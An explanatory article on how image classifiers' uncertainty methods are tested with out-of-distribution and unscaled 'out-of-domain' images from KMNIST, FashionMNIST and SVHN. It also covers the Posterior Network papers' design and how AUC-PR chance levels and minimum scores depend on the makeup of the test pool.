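# Out-of-distribution and out-of-domain test images: how scaled and unscaled KMNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN are used to test uncertainty methods

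## Why are classifiers tested on images from other datasets?

An image classifier is a program that assigns every image to one class from a fixed list. A classifier for handwritten digits learns ten classes, 0 to 9, from a training set of labelled digit images. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not belong with the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to the digit classifier. Since 2016, researchers have usually tested this ability by training a classifier on one public dataset, giving it images from another, and checking whether its uncertainty goes up.

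The problem starts with the way most neural networks produce their answers. The network computes one number per class, the logit $z_k$, and a final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, with no entry for "none of these", so a digit classifier labels a shoe as a digit. Giving each digit 10% would be a reasonable way to represent uncertainty, but this rarely happens. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attributed this to the exponential function, which grows so fast that a small change in a logit can change the probabilities a lot. For example, if nine of ten logits are 0, raising the tenth from 2 to 5 raises the probability of its class from 45% to 94%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel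 fed random noise to a classifier for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

An uncertainty score is a number that accompanies the predicted label and should be high in cases like these. A hospital could then send every scan with a score above some threshold to a doctor. These scores are hard to check because, as Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) pointed out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, the true uncertainty of a prediction is usually unknown. On ordinary test images one can at least check calibration, meaning whether predictions with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Calibration doesn't help when a digit classifier is given a picture of a shoe, because no digit is the correct label.

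With images from a second dataset, experimenters can test a classifier's uncertainty without deciding how uncertain it should be about any single image. They know which dataset each image came from, so they can require the classifier to be more uncertain about images from the second dataset than about images from the one it was trained on.

In-distribution (ID) data consists of test images from the same source as the training images, such as MNIST digits held back from training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data is generally anything from a different source. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) separates shifted versions of the test images, which still belong to a known class, from images in completely different datasets, which belong to none. A classifier trained on MNIST can label a rotated 7 correctly or incorrectly, but any label it gives a shoe is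 wrong, so the only thing to measure is how uncertain it is about that label.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the label that remains however much data one collects. For example, some scrawled digits could be a 0 or a 6, and more examples of handwriting would not settle which one the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about inputs of this kind, as when a digit classifier is shown a shoe. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty and, in the limit, eliminate it. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) add in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that this requires a family of models that can represent the truth.

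The cross-dataset test is mainly about epistemic uncertainty, which a plain softmax output cannot represent. A network might give 50% to 0 and 50% to 6 because the digit is ambiguous, or it might give the same output for an image of a shoe because the logits happened to fall that way. Sale and colleagues explain that the probabilities come from one trained model, and that training has discarded every other model that might have fitted the data about as well. The output doesn't show how far those other models would have disagreed. To represent epistemic uncertainty, a method needs a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities.

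### The Dirichlet distribution

The Dirichlet distribution is the usual choice for that upper level. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ for each class $c$, and it gives a set of class probabilities $(p_1, \dots, p_C)$ a density proportional to

$$\prod_{c=1}^{C} p_c^{\alpha_c - 1}$$

One can read the parameters as counts of evidence. Every class starts at 1, which makes all sets of probabilities equally likely, and each example of a class adds 1 to its count. The expected probability of class $c$ is then its parameter $\alpha_c$ divided by $\alpha_0$, the sum of all the parameters, which is also called the total evidence. With three classes, three parameter settings cover the cases that matter here.

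| Parameters | Total evidence | Expected probabilities | Standard deviation of the first probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.24 | Ignorance |
| (100, 1, 1) | 102 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | A confident class |
| (100, 100, 100) | 300 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.03 | A known tie |

The first and last rows have the same expected probabilities, so a softmax classifier would output the same three numbers for both, but their Dirichlet parameters differ. With (1, 1, 1), the true probabilities could be almost anything, and epistemic uncertainty is high. With (100, 100, 100), there is plenty of evidence that inputs like this one split evenly among the three classes, so the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Low total evidence therefore signals high epistemic uncertainty.

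The counting is a metaphor, though, because a Dirichlet-based model is a neural network that outputs the parameters for each image without counting anything. Whether the total evidence actually falls for an image of a shoe depends on how the network computes those parameters.

### Three ways to get an uncertainty score

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on at test time and runs the same image through the network several times. Each pass gives slightly different probabilities. Their average is the prediction, and their spread is a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

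Deep ensembles get the spread in predictions from separate networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks (they recommend five) on the same data, each with a different random starting point and data order, and average their probabilities. The networks should mostly agree where the training data determines the answer, but can differ more on unfamiliar inputs.

Prior Networks, from Malinin and Gales, need only one network and one forward pass because the network outputs Dirichlet parameters directly. The training target for an ID image is a large parameter for the correct class and 1 for every other class. Training also uses a supplied set of OOD examples, whose target is 1 for every class. The model thus learns to output high evidence for the ID images and low evidence for the OOD examples.

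That last method needs OOD examples for training, but no set of examples can cover everything that is not a digit. The network can still produce a large total for a foreign image unlike any of those examples. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) emphasized this problem in *Posterior Network*. Their own model, the Posterior Network or PostNet, is trained without OOD examples. Dropout and ensembles don't need them either, but they require several passes for every image.

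A common way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, given several predictions, uses entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the classes. If one network in an ensemble of two gives 100% to class 0 and the other gives 100% to class 6, their average is 50/50. The average has an entropy of one bit, but each network's prediction has an entropy of zero, so the whole bit comes from disagreement and counts as epistemic. If both networks had given 50/50, the whole bit would have counted as aleatoric. In general, the entropy of the average equals the average entropy of the members, which is the aleatoric part, plus the mutual information, which is the epistemic part. This split is widely used but disputed. Wimmer and others criticized it for lacking properties one would expect of such a measure, and Sale and colleagues take up that criticism and propose using variances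 instead. Testing on images from other datasets cannot settle the dispute, because it only shows whether a score is higher for one group of images than for another.

### Where the test came from

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and the practice of reusing existing datasets for it. Earlier work on anomalies in deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data, which made results hard to compare. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested an MNIST classifier on handwritten characters from many alphabets (Omniglot), typeface letters (notMNIST), grey versions of small colour photographs, and noise. They tested classifiers of colour photographs on pictures of scenes.

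The average top probability was 86% on Omniglot and 92% on notMNIST, compared with 91% on noise, so it was badly misleading as a measure of confidence. But real digits tended to get even higher values, so ranking images by their top probability separated digits from other images fairly well. Later methods used this ranking as a baseline.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the same idea to compare ensembles with dropout. They trained on MNIST and tested on notMNIST, a dataset of letters, then trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on photographs of objects. In both experiments, dropout gave confident predictions for some images from the other dataset. The ensembles' predictions were more spread out across the classes, and adding networks spread them out further. Among the notMNIST letters, the ensemble members agreed most on I, which looks like a 1. It is not clear that a classifier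 should be highly uncertain about an image that resembles a known class, even if the image comes from another dataset.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared a range of methods on shifted images and on images from other datasets, again testing MNIST classifiers on notMNIST. They wrote that most methods were "confidently wrong about completely OOD data". Stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution over the network's weights, did best in that experiment but was the least accurate on ordinary digits. On colour photographs, temperature scaling, a simple adjustment to the softmax after training, gave the most spread-out predictions for images from other datasets, but it left the classifier poorly calibrated on heavily blurred or distorted versions of photographs like those it was trained on. A good result on one pair of datasets was therefore weak evidence of how a method would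 do on another pair or under another kind of shift.

### The five datasets

Charpentier and colleagues kept the cross-dataset design and chose five image datasets for it.

| Dataset | Content | Image format | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 70,000 |
| KMNIST | Cursive Japanese characters | 28 × 28, grey | 70,000 |
| FashionMNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags | 28 × 28, grey | 70,000 |
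| CIFAR10 | Animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 60,000 |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers | 32 × 32, colour | Over 600,000 |

Each dataset has ten classes, and the three grey ones (MNIST, KMNIST and FashionMNIST) share a format by design. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) designed *Fashion-MNIST* as a harder replacement for MNIST that researchers could use without changing their code. They took product pictures from the online shop Zalando, trimmed them, shrank them until the longest edge was 28 pixels, inverted light and dark, and stored them in the MNIST file format with the same split of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The classes include sneakers and ankle boots, so researchers who test a digit classifier on FashionMNIST do show it pictures of shoes.

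KMNIST followed a year later, in *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018). Its images are characters scanned from 35 books printed in the 18th century, in a cursive script that most Japanese readers can no longer read. It has ten classes to match MNIST, each a hiragana character with 6,000 training and 1,000 test images. Several of these characters have more than one written form, so a single class can contain very different shapes, which makes KMNIST harder to learn than MNIST. A small convolutional network reached 95.1% accuracy on KMNIST and 99.1% on MNIST. When KMNIST is used to test a classifier trained on another dataset, its labels are ignored and only the appearance of its images matters. They show isolated pen strokes on a plain background, so they look much more like handwritten digits than FashionMNIST's images of clothing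 do.

CIFAR10 is a set of small photographs whose classes include airplanes, trucks, frogs and horses. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 6,000 images per class, with 50,000 images in total for training and 10,000 for testing. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits from Google's street photographs. Hugging Face describes it as similar in flavour to MNIST but significantly harder, since the digits appear in natural scenes. TensorFlow lists 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 extra images.

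These datasets are small, and researchers still use several of them. For example, *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) uses MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 to benchmark a quantum machine-learning model.

Charpentier and colleagues test an MNIST classifier on KMNIST and FashionMNIST, and a CIFAR10 classifier on SVHN. The datasets in each pair have the same image size and number of colour channels, so the network accepts the other dataset's images unchanged, and an uncertainty method cannot detect them by their format. The paired datasets also have no classes in common. MNIST and SVHN would not meet this condition even after resizing, because both contain digits. A house number 7 has a correct label in an MNIST classifier, so low uncertainty about it could be justified.

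Even when two datasets store images in the same format, testers must still choose how to scale the pixel values. Charpentier and colleagues ran every pairing twice, once with the images from the other dataset on the same 0-to-1 scale as the training images and once with them left at 0 to 255. They called the unscaled version out-of-domain (OODom).

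## How are the scaled and unscaled test sets built?

Image files usually store each pixel of a grey picture as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and each pixel of a colour picture as three such numbers. Programmers normally divide every value by 255 to put it between 0 and 1, because neural networks tend to train more reliably on small inputs. To build the out-of-domain (OODom) set, testers skip this division for images that come from a different dataset than the training images, and keep it for everything else. Charpentier and colleagues list their dataset pairs for download in a code repository, with no separate entry for OODom because it uses the same KMNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN images.

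Dividing pixel values by 255 is a routine preprocessing step. For example, DEEL's *SCALE method*, a tutorial on OOD detection that uses CIFAR10 and SVHN, does this before normalising the colour channels. If someone forgot the division in a working system, the classifier would receive values like those in the OODom set.

### The procedure

For MNIST, the procedure of Charpentier and colleagues comes down to these steps:

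1. Split all 70,000 digits at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, which gives 42,000, 14,000 and 14,000 images.
2. Train the classifier on the training digits, scaled to [0, 1].
3. Run the test digits through the classifier on the same scale and record its uncertainty about each one. These are the ID images.
4. Do the same with KMNIST images scaled to [0, 1]. These are the OOD images.
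5. Run the KMNIST images through again at [0, 255]. These are the OODom images.
6. Repeat the last two steps with FashionMNIST.

The classifier stays the same from the third step on, and no model trains on OODom images. CIFAR10 is split into sets of 36,000, 12,000 and 12,000 photographs, and the images from outside the dataset come from SVHN.

Charpentier and colleagues trained and tested every model on five random splits instead of the official splits, because a method can end up tuned to one particular division of the data. Their splits leave fewer images for training (36,000 CIFAR10 photographs instead of the official 50,000), and they noticed that all the models were more accurate with a larger training set. Their accuracy figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of papers that use the official split.

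They report the mean of the five results and its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{5}$. A small standard error means the result barely depends on the split or the random starting weights. It doesn't show how the method would do with a different foreign dataset, because all five runs use the same foreign dataset.

One experiment, on artificially blurred and distorted CIFAR10 photographs, used the official split instead of a random one. The distorted photographs are altered copies of the official test images, so a random split could have put some of the clean originals into the training set.

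### One image on both routes

A pixel with the value 0.5 on the scaled route has the value 127.5 on the unscaled route (in practice 127 or 128, since files store whole numbers). To see what this does to a whole image, treat it as a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and compute its norm, which is its distance from an all-black image:

$$\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_n^2}$$

Multiplying every pixel by 255 multiplies the image's norm by 255. This holds, for example, for a simplified 784-pixel KMNIST character with 150 white pixels on a black background.

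| | Scaled (OOD) | Unscaled (OODom) |
|---|---|---|
| Black pixel | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-grey pixel | 0.5 | 127.5 |
| White pixel | 1 | 255 |
| Norm of the character | 12.2 | 3,123 |
| Norm of an all-white image | 28 | 7,140 |

A scaled image of this size has a norm of at most 28, and two scaled images are at most 28 apart. The unscaled character is about 3,111 from the nearest possible scaled image, more than a hundred times that maximum. Even a nearly black unscaled image can fall outside the range of scaled images, since a single pixel with a stored value of 29 pushes the norm past 28. Scaled colour images have 3,072 values each, so their maximum norm is about 55.

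An unscaled image has the same pattern as a scaled one. Black pixels are 0 in both, and a pixel twice as bright as its neighbour is still twice as bright. An unscaled image would show the same Japanese character in an ordinary image viewer, because image viewers are designed for values from 0 to 255. These values are unusual only for the classifier, which was trained on values between 0 and 1.

### Why use such an extreme test?

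Charpentier and colleagues introduced OODom as an extreme case of OOD data. They argued that a model should easily detect inputs extremely far from anything in its training data, but found that many of the methods they compared had a lot of trouble doing so.

By this argument, passing the OODom test is a minimum requirement. If a method's uncertainty is supposed to rise as inputs get further from the training data, it should certainly be high for inputs a hundred times further away than any valid image could be. Failing is therefore stronger evidence against a method than passing is in its favor, because the test doesn't involve any subtle differences.

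A line of code that rejects any image with a pixel above 1 would catch practically the whole OODom set without an uncertainty method, so a good OODom score has little direct practical value for images. But this check only works if one knows the valid range in advance, and many kinds of data have no such range.

Charpentier and colleagues discuss this difference because they also test their model on tables of measurements. In one of them, Sensorless Drive, each row holds 49 measurements of an electric motor's behaviour, and the model has to assign it to one of 11 classes. They scale each column with the smallest and largest values in the training data:

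$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

If the training values in a column run from 2 to 10, a test value of 14 is scaled to 1.5. The 14 is a valid reading, and the motor may just have drawn more current than before. An ordinary test sample can therefore fall outside [0, 1]. Charpentier and colleagues suggest this as one reason the competing methods did worse on the tables than on the images.

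Pixel values have fixed limits, so all valid images lie in the same box once they are scaled. A distribution can therefore cover the whole box. One example is uniform noise, which gives every pixel a random value in the valid range. Charpentier and colleagues used such noise as the OOD examples that Prior Networks need for training. They didn't train these models on the actual OOD test data, because that would have made the comparison unfair. They explain that OODom is challenging with images because unscaled images lie outside the box, so noise from inside it gives a Prior Network no training examples like them.

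One Prior Network for MNIST used FashionMNIST as its OOD training examples. For that model, scaled FashionMNIST images are a familiar kind of input, but KMNIST and the unscaled versions of both datasets are still unfamiliar. To interpret any Prior Network score fairly, readers therefore need to know which OOD examples the model was trained on.

OOD data is also difficult to find for tables. No second dataset had the same motor measurements, so Charpentier and colleagues removed two of the 11 motor classes from the training data and used them as OOD data. In Segment, a smaller table that describes patches of outdoor images, they removed the class "sky". They did not run an OODom test on either table.

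### Later versions of the test

In *Natural Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021) also used the OODom test on NatPN, the Posterior Network's successor, and extended the test to other kinds of data. They define OODom data as "not normalized in [0,1]", but they also standardise all their inputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Standardised training images contain negative values and values above 1, so the classifier did not learn on a [0, 1] scale.

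Neither the main text nor the appendix on datasets specifies how the OODom inputs are processed. They could enter the network as raw values or go through a standardisation step meant for smaller numbers, and which of these happens affects how large the final values are. The factor of 255, which is exact for the 2020 image tests, may therefore not be exact for the later ones.

For images, Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues also train on FashionMNIST, using MNIST and KMNIST as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. They test CIFAR10 classifiers on celebrity photographs (CelebA) as well as on SVHN. They leave out two other popular choices, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, because both contain animals and vehicles similar to those in CIFAR10, and they doubt that these images count as OOD.

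They also run OODom tests on three datasets that are not ordinary image classification:

- Sensorless Drive again, alongside the test with two motor classes removed.
- Bike Sharing, a table for predicting how many people rent a bike in a given hour. They train on summer data and use the other three seasons as OOD data.
- NYU Depth v2, a set of room photographs in which the model estimates the distance at every pixel. The OOD data consists of classrooms, churches and street scenes from a moving car.

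These tests probably differ in difficulty, even though they share a name. Leaving out the scaling always has the same effect on a pixel, but its effect on a table depends on each column's units. If one column holds values in the thousands and another holds fractions, the raw values would be far larger than the scaled ones in the first column and close to them in the second. Recording the same lengths in millimetres instead of metres would make the unscaled values a thousand times larger.

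The Prior Networks also have different training data in the 2021 paper. For MNIST they train on FashionMNIST, and for CIFAR10 on SVHN, so their scores on scaled SVHN are for a dataset they trained on. For the motor data, which has no companion dataset, they train on random noise from a normal distribution. Prior Network scores from the 2020 and 2021 papers can therefore come from quite different models, even when the test images are the same. Most of the 2021 results come from five runs with different random seeds, but the depth-estimation results come from a single run and have no standard error.

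### What the design can separate

These tests vary what an image shows and the scale of its values. This gives four possible combinations for an MNIST classifier, and Charpentier and colleagues use three of them.

| | Values in [0, 1] | Values in [0, 255] |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | ID | Missing control |
| KMNIST or FashionMNIST | OOD | OODom |

The out-of-distribution (OOD) and out-of-domain (OODom) sets contain the same images, so any difference between a method's scores on the two comes from the scale. If a method detects scaled images of shoes well but unscaled ones badly, it fails because the unscaled pixel values are 255 times larger.

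The OODom score is harder to interpret because it measures how well the uncertainty separates unscaled shoes from scaled digits, which differ in both content and scale. A method could get a perfect score by responding only to the size of the pixel values, without representing any difference between a shoe and a digit.

Testing a method on MNIST digits multiplied by 255 would help separate the effect of scale from that of content. If the method were just as uncertain about those digits as about unscaled FashionMNIST shoes, scale alone would be enough to explain its OODom score. If it were much less uncertain about the digits, content would still matter at that scale. Charpentier and colleagues don't report this control in the Posterior Network paper.

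There is a theoretical reason to expect density-based models to treat the digits as unfamiliar too. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues prove, under some conditions on the network and the density, that multiplying almost any input by larger and larger factors drives NatPN's evidence towards zero. The proof doesn't depend on what the image shows, so it applies to digits as well as clothing. However, the result holds in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a factor of 255 is large enough for a particular trained network.

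The control would also make high uncertainty harder to interpret than it is for foreign images. A 7 multiplied by 255 is still a 7, and the classifier might still label it correctly. High uncertainty would then be a useful warning about a preprocessing fault but a misplaced judgement about the label. With unscaled digits, testers could measure accuracy alongside uncertainty.

Even in the scaled test, the images differ in more than their subject. A shirt, for instance, fills more of the frame than a pen stroke. An image with 300 white pixels has a norm about 1.7 times that of an image with 100, since $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$. That's tiny compared with a factor of 255, but a method could still partly rely on overall brightness to tell FashionMNIST from MNIST. This is less of a problem with KMNIST because its images, like MNIST's, consist of strokes on a plain background.

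### Other meanings of "out-of-domain"

The name OODom makes the most sense if "domain" has its mathematical meaning, the set of inputs on which a function is defined. Charpentier and colleagues use the word this way when they describe the input domain of images as bounded and that of tables as unbounded. Elsewhere in the same paper, they use it to mean the kind of data, writing that no other datasets come from the same domain as their tables. Most other researchers don't mean value ranges when they write "out-of-domain".

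"Out-of-domain" is often just a synonym for OOD. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, use "out-domain" for SVHN images given to a CIFAR10 classifier. They define in-domain and out-domain images by the distributions they come from, so their out-domain set corresponds to what Charpentier and colleagues call OOD. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, use "in-domain" as the opposite of "out-of-distribution".

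The term can also refer to familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, which researchers call domain shift. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system learned from ordinary road scenes and then encounters extreme weather. The known labels still apply because the scenes still contain cars and pedestrians. In covariate shift, a closely related term, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

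In work on chatbots and voice assistants, an out-of-domain query is usually a request outside the topics the system handles, such as asking a banking assistant about tomorrow's weather. The query may be ordinary English, and the term does not refer to the numerical range of the input.

More recent work still uses the same dataset pairs, generally under the name OOD. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) compares MNIST with FashionMNIST and KMNIST, and CIFAR10 with SVHN, and calls FashionMNIST, KMNIST and SVHN "out-of-distribution". It discusses domain adaptation, which aims to make a model work under domain shift, under a separate heading. When comparing results across papers, checking the preprocessing is safer than relying on the label, because an "out-of-domain" SVHN score could refer to scaled or unscaled images.

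## How is detection scored, and what score does chance give?

To score an uncertainty method, testers pool the in-distribution (ID) test images with the foreign images and sort them from most to least certain. The method does well if the ID images come first. Charpentier and colleagues do this separately for each foreign dataset and each scale. For example, they pool the MNIST test digits once with scaled KMNIST characters and once with unscaled ones.

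The score depends only on how the images rank by confidence. A classifier that gave every digit a confidence of 51% and every shoe a confidence of 50% would get a perfect score.

### Which numbers are ranked?

Charpentier and colleagues sort each pool in two ways and report a score for each. They call one aleatoric and the other epistemic.

| | Dirichlet-based models | Dropout and ensembles |
|---|---|---|
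| Aleatoric | Highest expected class probability, $\max_c \alpha_c / \alpha_0$ | Highest class probability after averaging the predictions |
| Epistemic | Total evidence, $\alpha_0$ | Inverse of the variance between the predictions |

Charpentier and colleagues use ten passes for dropout and ten networks for the ensemble. They invert the variance because predictions that agree closely should count as certain.

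The epistemic and aleatoric rankings can differ. Suppose a model with three classes outputs the parameters (100, 100, 100) for one image and (100, 1, 1) for another. The epistemic ranking places the first image higher because its total evidence is 300, compared with 102 for the second. The aleatoric ranking places the second higher because its highest expected probability is 0.98, compared with 0.33 for the first. The aleatoric ranking also gives (100, 100, 100) and (1, 1, 1) the same score, although the first reflects strong evidence for a tie and the second reflects little evidence for any class, so the name "aleatoric" is a bit loose. Foreign images can end up at the bottom of either ranking.

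On some pools, the choice between aleatoric and epistemic rankings matters a lot. When Charpentier and colleagues tested a small CIFAR10 network with dropout on scaled SVHN images, it scored 72.9 with the aleatoric ranking and 41.7 with the epistemic one. The Posterior Network (PostNet) scored 72.8 with both. The two methods are therefore nearly tied on the aleatoric ranking, but PostNet leads by 31 points on the epistemic one.

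For the MNIST pools, Charpentier and colleagues also tried mutual information, the measure of disagreement from the entropy split, instead of total evidence and variance. The scores changed little; the ensemble's score on scaled KMNIST, for example, went from 97.2 to 97.4.

### Scoring six images by hand

Suppose that a digit classifier gets three digits and three pictures from FashionMNIST, and that the total evidence puts them in the order below. A tester can accept images from the top of the list down to any row and reject the rest. Precision is the share of accepted images that are ID, and recall is the share of all ID images that the tester has accepted:

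$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{accepted ID images}}{\text{all accepted images}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{accepted ID images}}{\text{all ID images}}$$

| Rank | Image | Total evidence | Precision down to here | Recall down to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digit | 900 | 1/1 = 100% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 2 | Sneaker | 700 | 1/2 = 50% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 3 | Digit | 400 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% |
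| 4 | Digit | 250 | 3/4 = 75% | 3/3 = 100% |
| 5 | Shirt | 60 | 3/5 = 60% | 3/3 = 100% |
| 6 | Ankle boot | 12 | 3/6 = 50% | 3/3 = 100% |

AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve. A common estimate is average precision, the mean of the precision values at the rows that hold an ID image. Here that gives (100 + 66.7 + 75) / 3 = 80.6. Charpentier and colleagues use ID images as the positive class, meaning the class the ranking should put first, and multiply AUC-PR by 100.

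Two other measures are common in work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image ranks above a randomly chosen foreign one. The six images form nine such pairs, and the order is wrong in two of them because the sneaker ranks above two digits. AUROC is therefore 7/9, or 77.8.
- The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of foreign images that a tester accepts when the threshold is just low enough to accept 95% of the ID images. With three digits this means accepting all three, which lets in the sneaker, so the rate is 1/3, or 33.3%. Lower is better.

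Average precision and the false-positive rate depend on which class is positive. If the tester instead treats the foreign images as positive and reads the list from the bottom, average precision rises from 80.6 to 86.7. The false-positive rate doubles to 66.7%, because catching the sneaker also means flagging two digits. AUROC stays at 77.8. Researchers differ in which class they choose. For example, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* computes the false-positive rate from outlier scores, which makes foreign images the natural positive class.

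AUC-PR also depends on how many foreign images are in the pool. If the tester adds an exact copy of each foreign image, the precision at the three digits becomes 1/1, 2/4 and 3/5, and average precision falls from 80.6 to 70.0. The classifier is no better or worse at telling digits from clothes, and AUROC and the false-positive rate don't change.

This sensitivity is also the reason to use AUC-PR. When positives are scarce, even a low false-positive rate can let in many false positives, and AUROC doesn't show this. In a pool of 14,000 digits and 70,000 foreign images, a method that accepts 95% of the digits and 5% of the foreign images accepts 13,300 digits and 3,500 foreign images, so about one accepted image in five is foreign. How useful that warning is depends on how realistic the mix is. In tests like these, the mix follows from the sizes of the datasets, and nobody has estimated how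 often a working digit classifier would receive Japanese characters.

### Chance and the lowest possible score

A random ranking has an AUROC of 50% whatever the share of ID images in the pool, but its AUC-PR is about equal to that share, $p$. If certainty is unrelated to where an image comes from, the accepted images are a random sample of the pool, so their precision is about $p$ however many the tester accepts. The precision-recall curve is then roughly flat at height $p$ and the area under it is about $p$, which is 50% only if half of the pool is ID.

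The lowest possible score is also above zero. In the worst ranking, every foreign image comes before every ID image. With three foreign images and three digits, the precision at the digits is 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, which averages to 38.3%. This ranking still gets some credit because a tester who accepts all six images also accepts the three digits.

For a large pool, one can work out the minimum from $p$ alone. To accept a fraction $r$ of the ID images in the worst ranking, a tester must first accept all the foreign ones. As a share of the whole pool, the accepted images then consist of $rp$ ID images and $1-p$ foreign images, so the precision is

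$$\frac{rp}{rp + 1 - p}$$

The area under this curve, from $r = 0$ to $r = 1$, is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{rp}{rp + 1 - p}\,dr = 1 - (1-p)\int_0^1 \frac{dr}{rp + 1 - p} = 1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\ln(1-p)$$

*Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) shows that no ranking can score below this minimum, because the number of false positives can never exceed the number of negatives in the pool. Raising the share of positives from 1% to 50% adds about 30 points to the minimum without any change to the method. For small pools, the exact minimum average precision is somewhat higher than the formula gives (38.3 instead of 30.7 for the six images), but with thousands of images the difference is negligible.

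### What are the chance levels in the PostNet paper?

Charpentier and colleagues don't say how many foreign images they put in each pool, and the README of their released code lists the dataset pairs without counts. The numbers of foreign images below are therefore inferred, and could be checked by running the notebooks in the code repository.

For CIFAR10, the random split leaves 12,000 test photographs. The official SVHN test set has 26,032 images. If these form the pool, then

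$$p = \frac{12{,}000}{38{,}032} = 0.3155$$

Chance is 31.6, and the minimum is

$$1 + \frac{0.6845}{0.3155}\ln(0.6845) = 0.1776$$

or 17.76 on the scale of 0 to 100. With the epistemic ranking, Charpentier and colleagues report exactly 17.76 on unscaled SVHN for two of the competing methods, a Prior Network and a single network trained to imitate an ensemble. Both scores have a standard error of 0.0. This match is good evidence for the inferred pool. If they had used the 73,257 SVHN training images as well, the minimum would have been about 5.6, and it would be a strange coincidence for two different methods to stop at 17.76.

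For MNIST there are 14,000 test digits, and KMNIST has 70,000 images in total. That makes $p$ exactly 1/6. Chance is 16.7, and the minimum is

$$1 + 5\ln\left(\frac{5}{6}\right) = 0.0884$$

or 8.84. The lowest score that Charpentier and colleagues report on unscaled KMNIST is 8.94. The official KMNIST test set of 10,000 images can't have been the whole foreign part of the pool, because the minimum would then have been 37.5. With 14,000 digits, a score as low as 8.94 requires at least 69,000 foreign images or so, which is nearly all of KMNIST. FashionMNIST has 70,000 images too, and the lowest score on its unscaled version is 8.96, so the same reasoning applies.

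A method scores at chance when its certainty carries no information about where an image comes from. The minimum score means that the method separates the two groups perfectly but in the wrong direction: it is more certain about every foreign image than about any ID image, which gives an AUROC of 0. Reversing the ranking would give a perfect score on that pool, but it would also reverse the ranking of scaled images, which the same method may have ranked correctly.

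The table adds two pools from the same paper. One comes from an extra CIFAR10 experiment on the official split, which has 10,000 test photographs. The other comes from Sensorless Drive, the motor dataset, with two of its 11 classes held out as foreign. The Sensorless Drive figures are based on the assumptions that all classes are the same size and that the pool contains every row of the two held-out classes.

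| Pool | ID inputs | Foreign inputs (inferred) | Chance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST with KMNIST or FashionMNIST | 14,000 | 70,000 | 16.7 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR10 with SVHN, official split | 10,000 | 26,032 | 27.8 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR10 with SVHN, random splits | 12,000 | 26,032 | 31.6 | 17.8 |
| Sensorless Drive | 9,574 | 10,638 | 47.4 | 28.7 |

### Can scores from different pools be compared?

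The chance level is below 50 on all of these pools, but it differs between them. A score of 40 is more than twice the chance level on the MNIST pools, moderately above it on the CIFAR10 pools, and below it on the motor data. For example, the ensemble scored 42.3 on unscaled KMNIST and 50.6 on the motor data with the epistemic ranking. The 42.3 is the better result, because 50.6 is only about three points above chance on the motor data.

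For the same reason, if a method scores 95 on an MNIST pool and 73 on a CIFAR10 pool, detection isn't necessarily 22 points harder on CIFAR10. Even the two CIFAR10 rows in the table have different chance levels, although both pair the same two datasets. Within a single pool, all methods have the same chance level and minimum, so comparing their scores is fair.

Boyd and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to rescale the score so that the worst ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1:

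$$\frac{\text{AUC-PR} - \text{minimum}}{1 - \text{minimum}}$$

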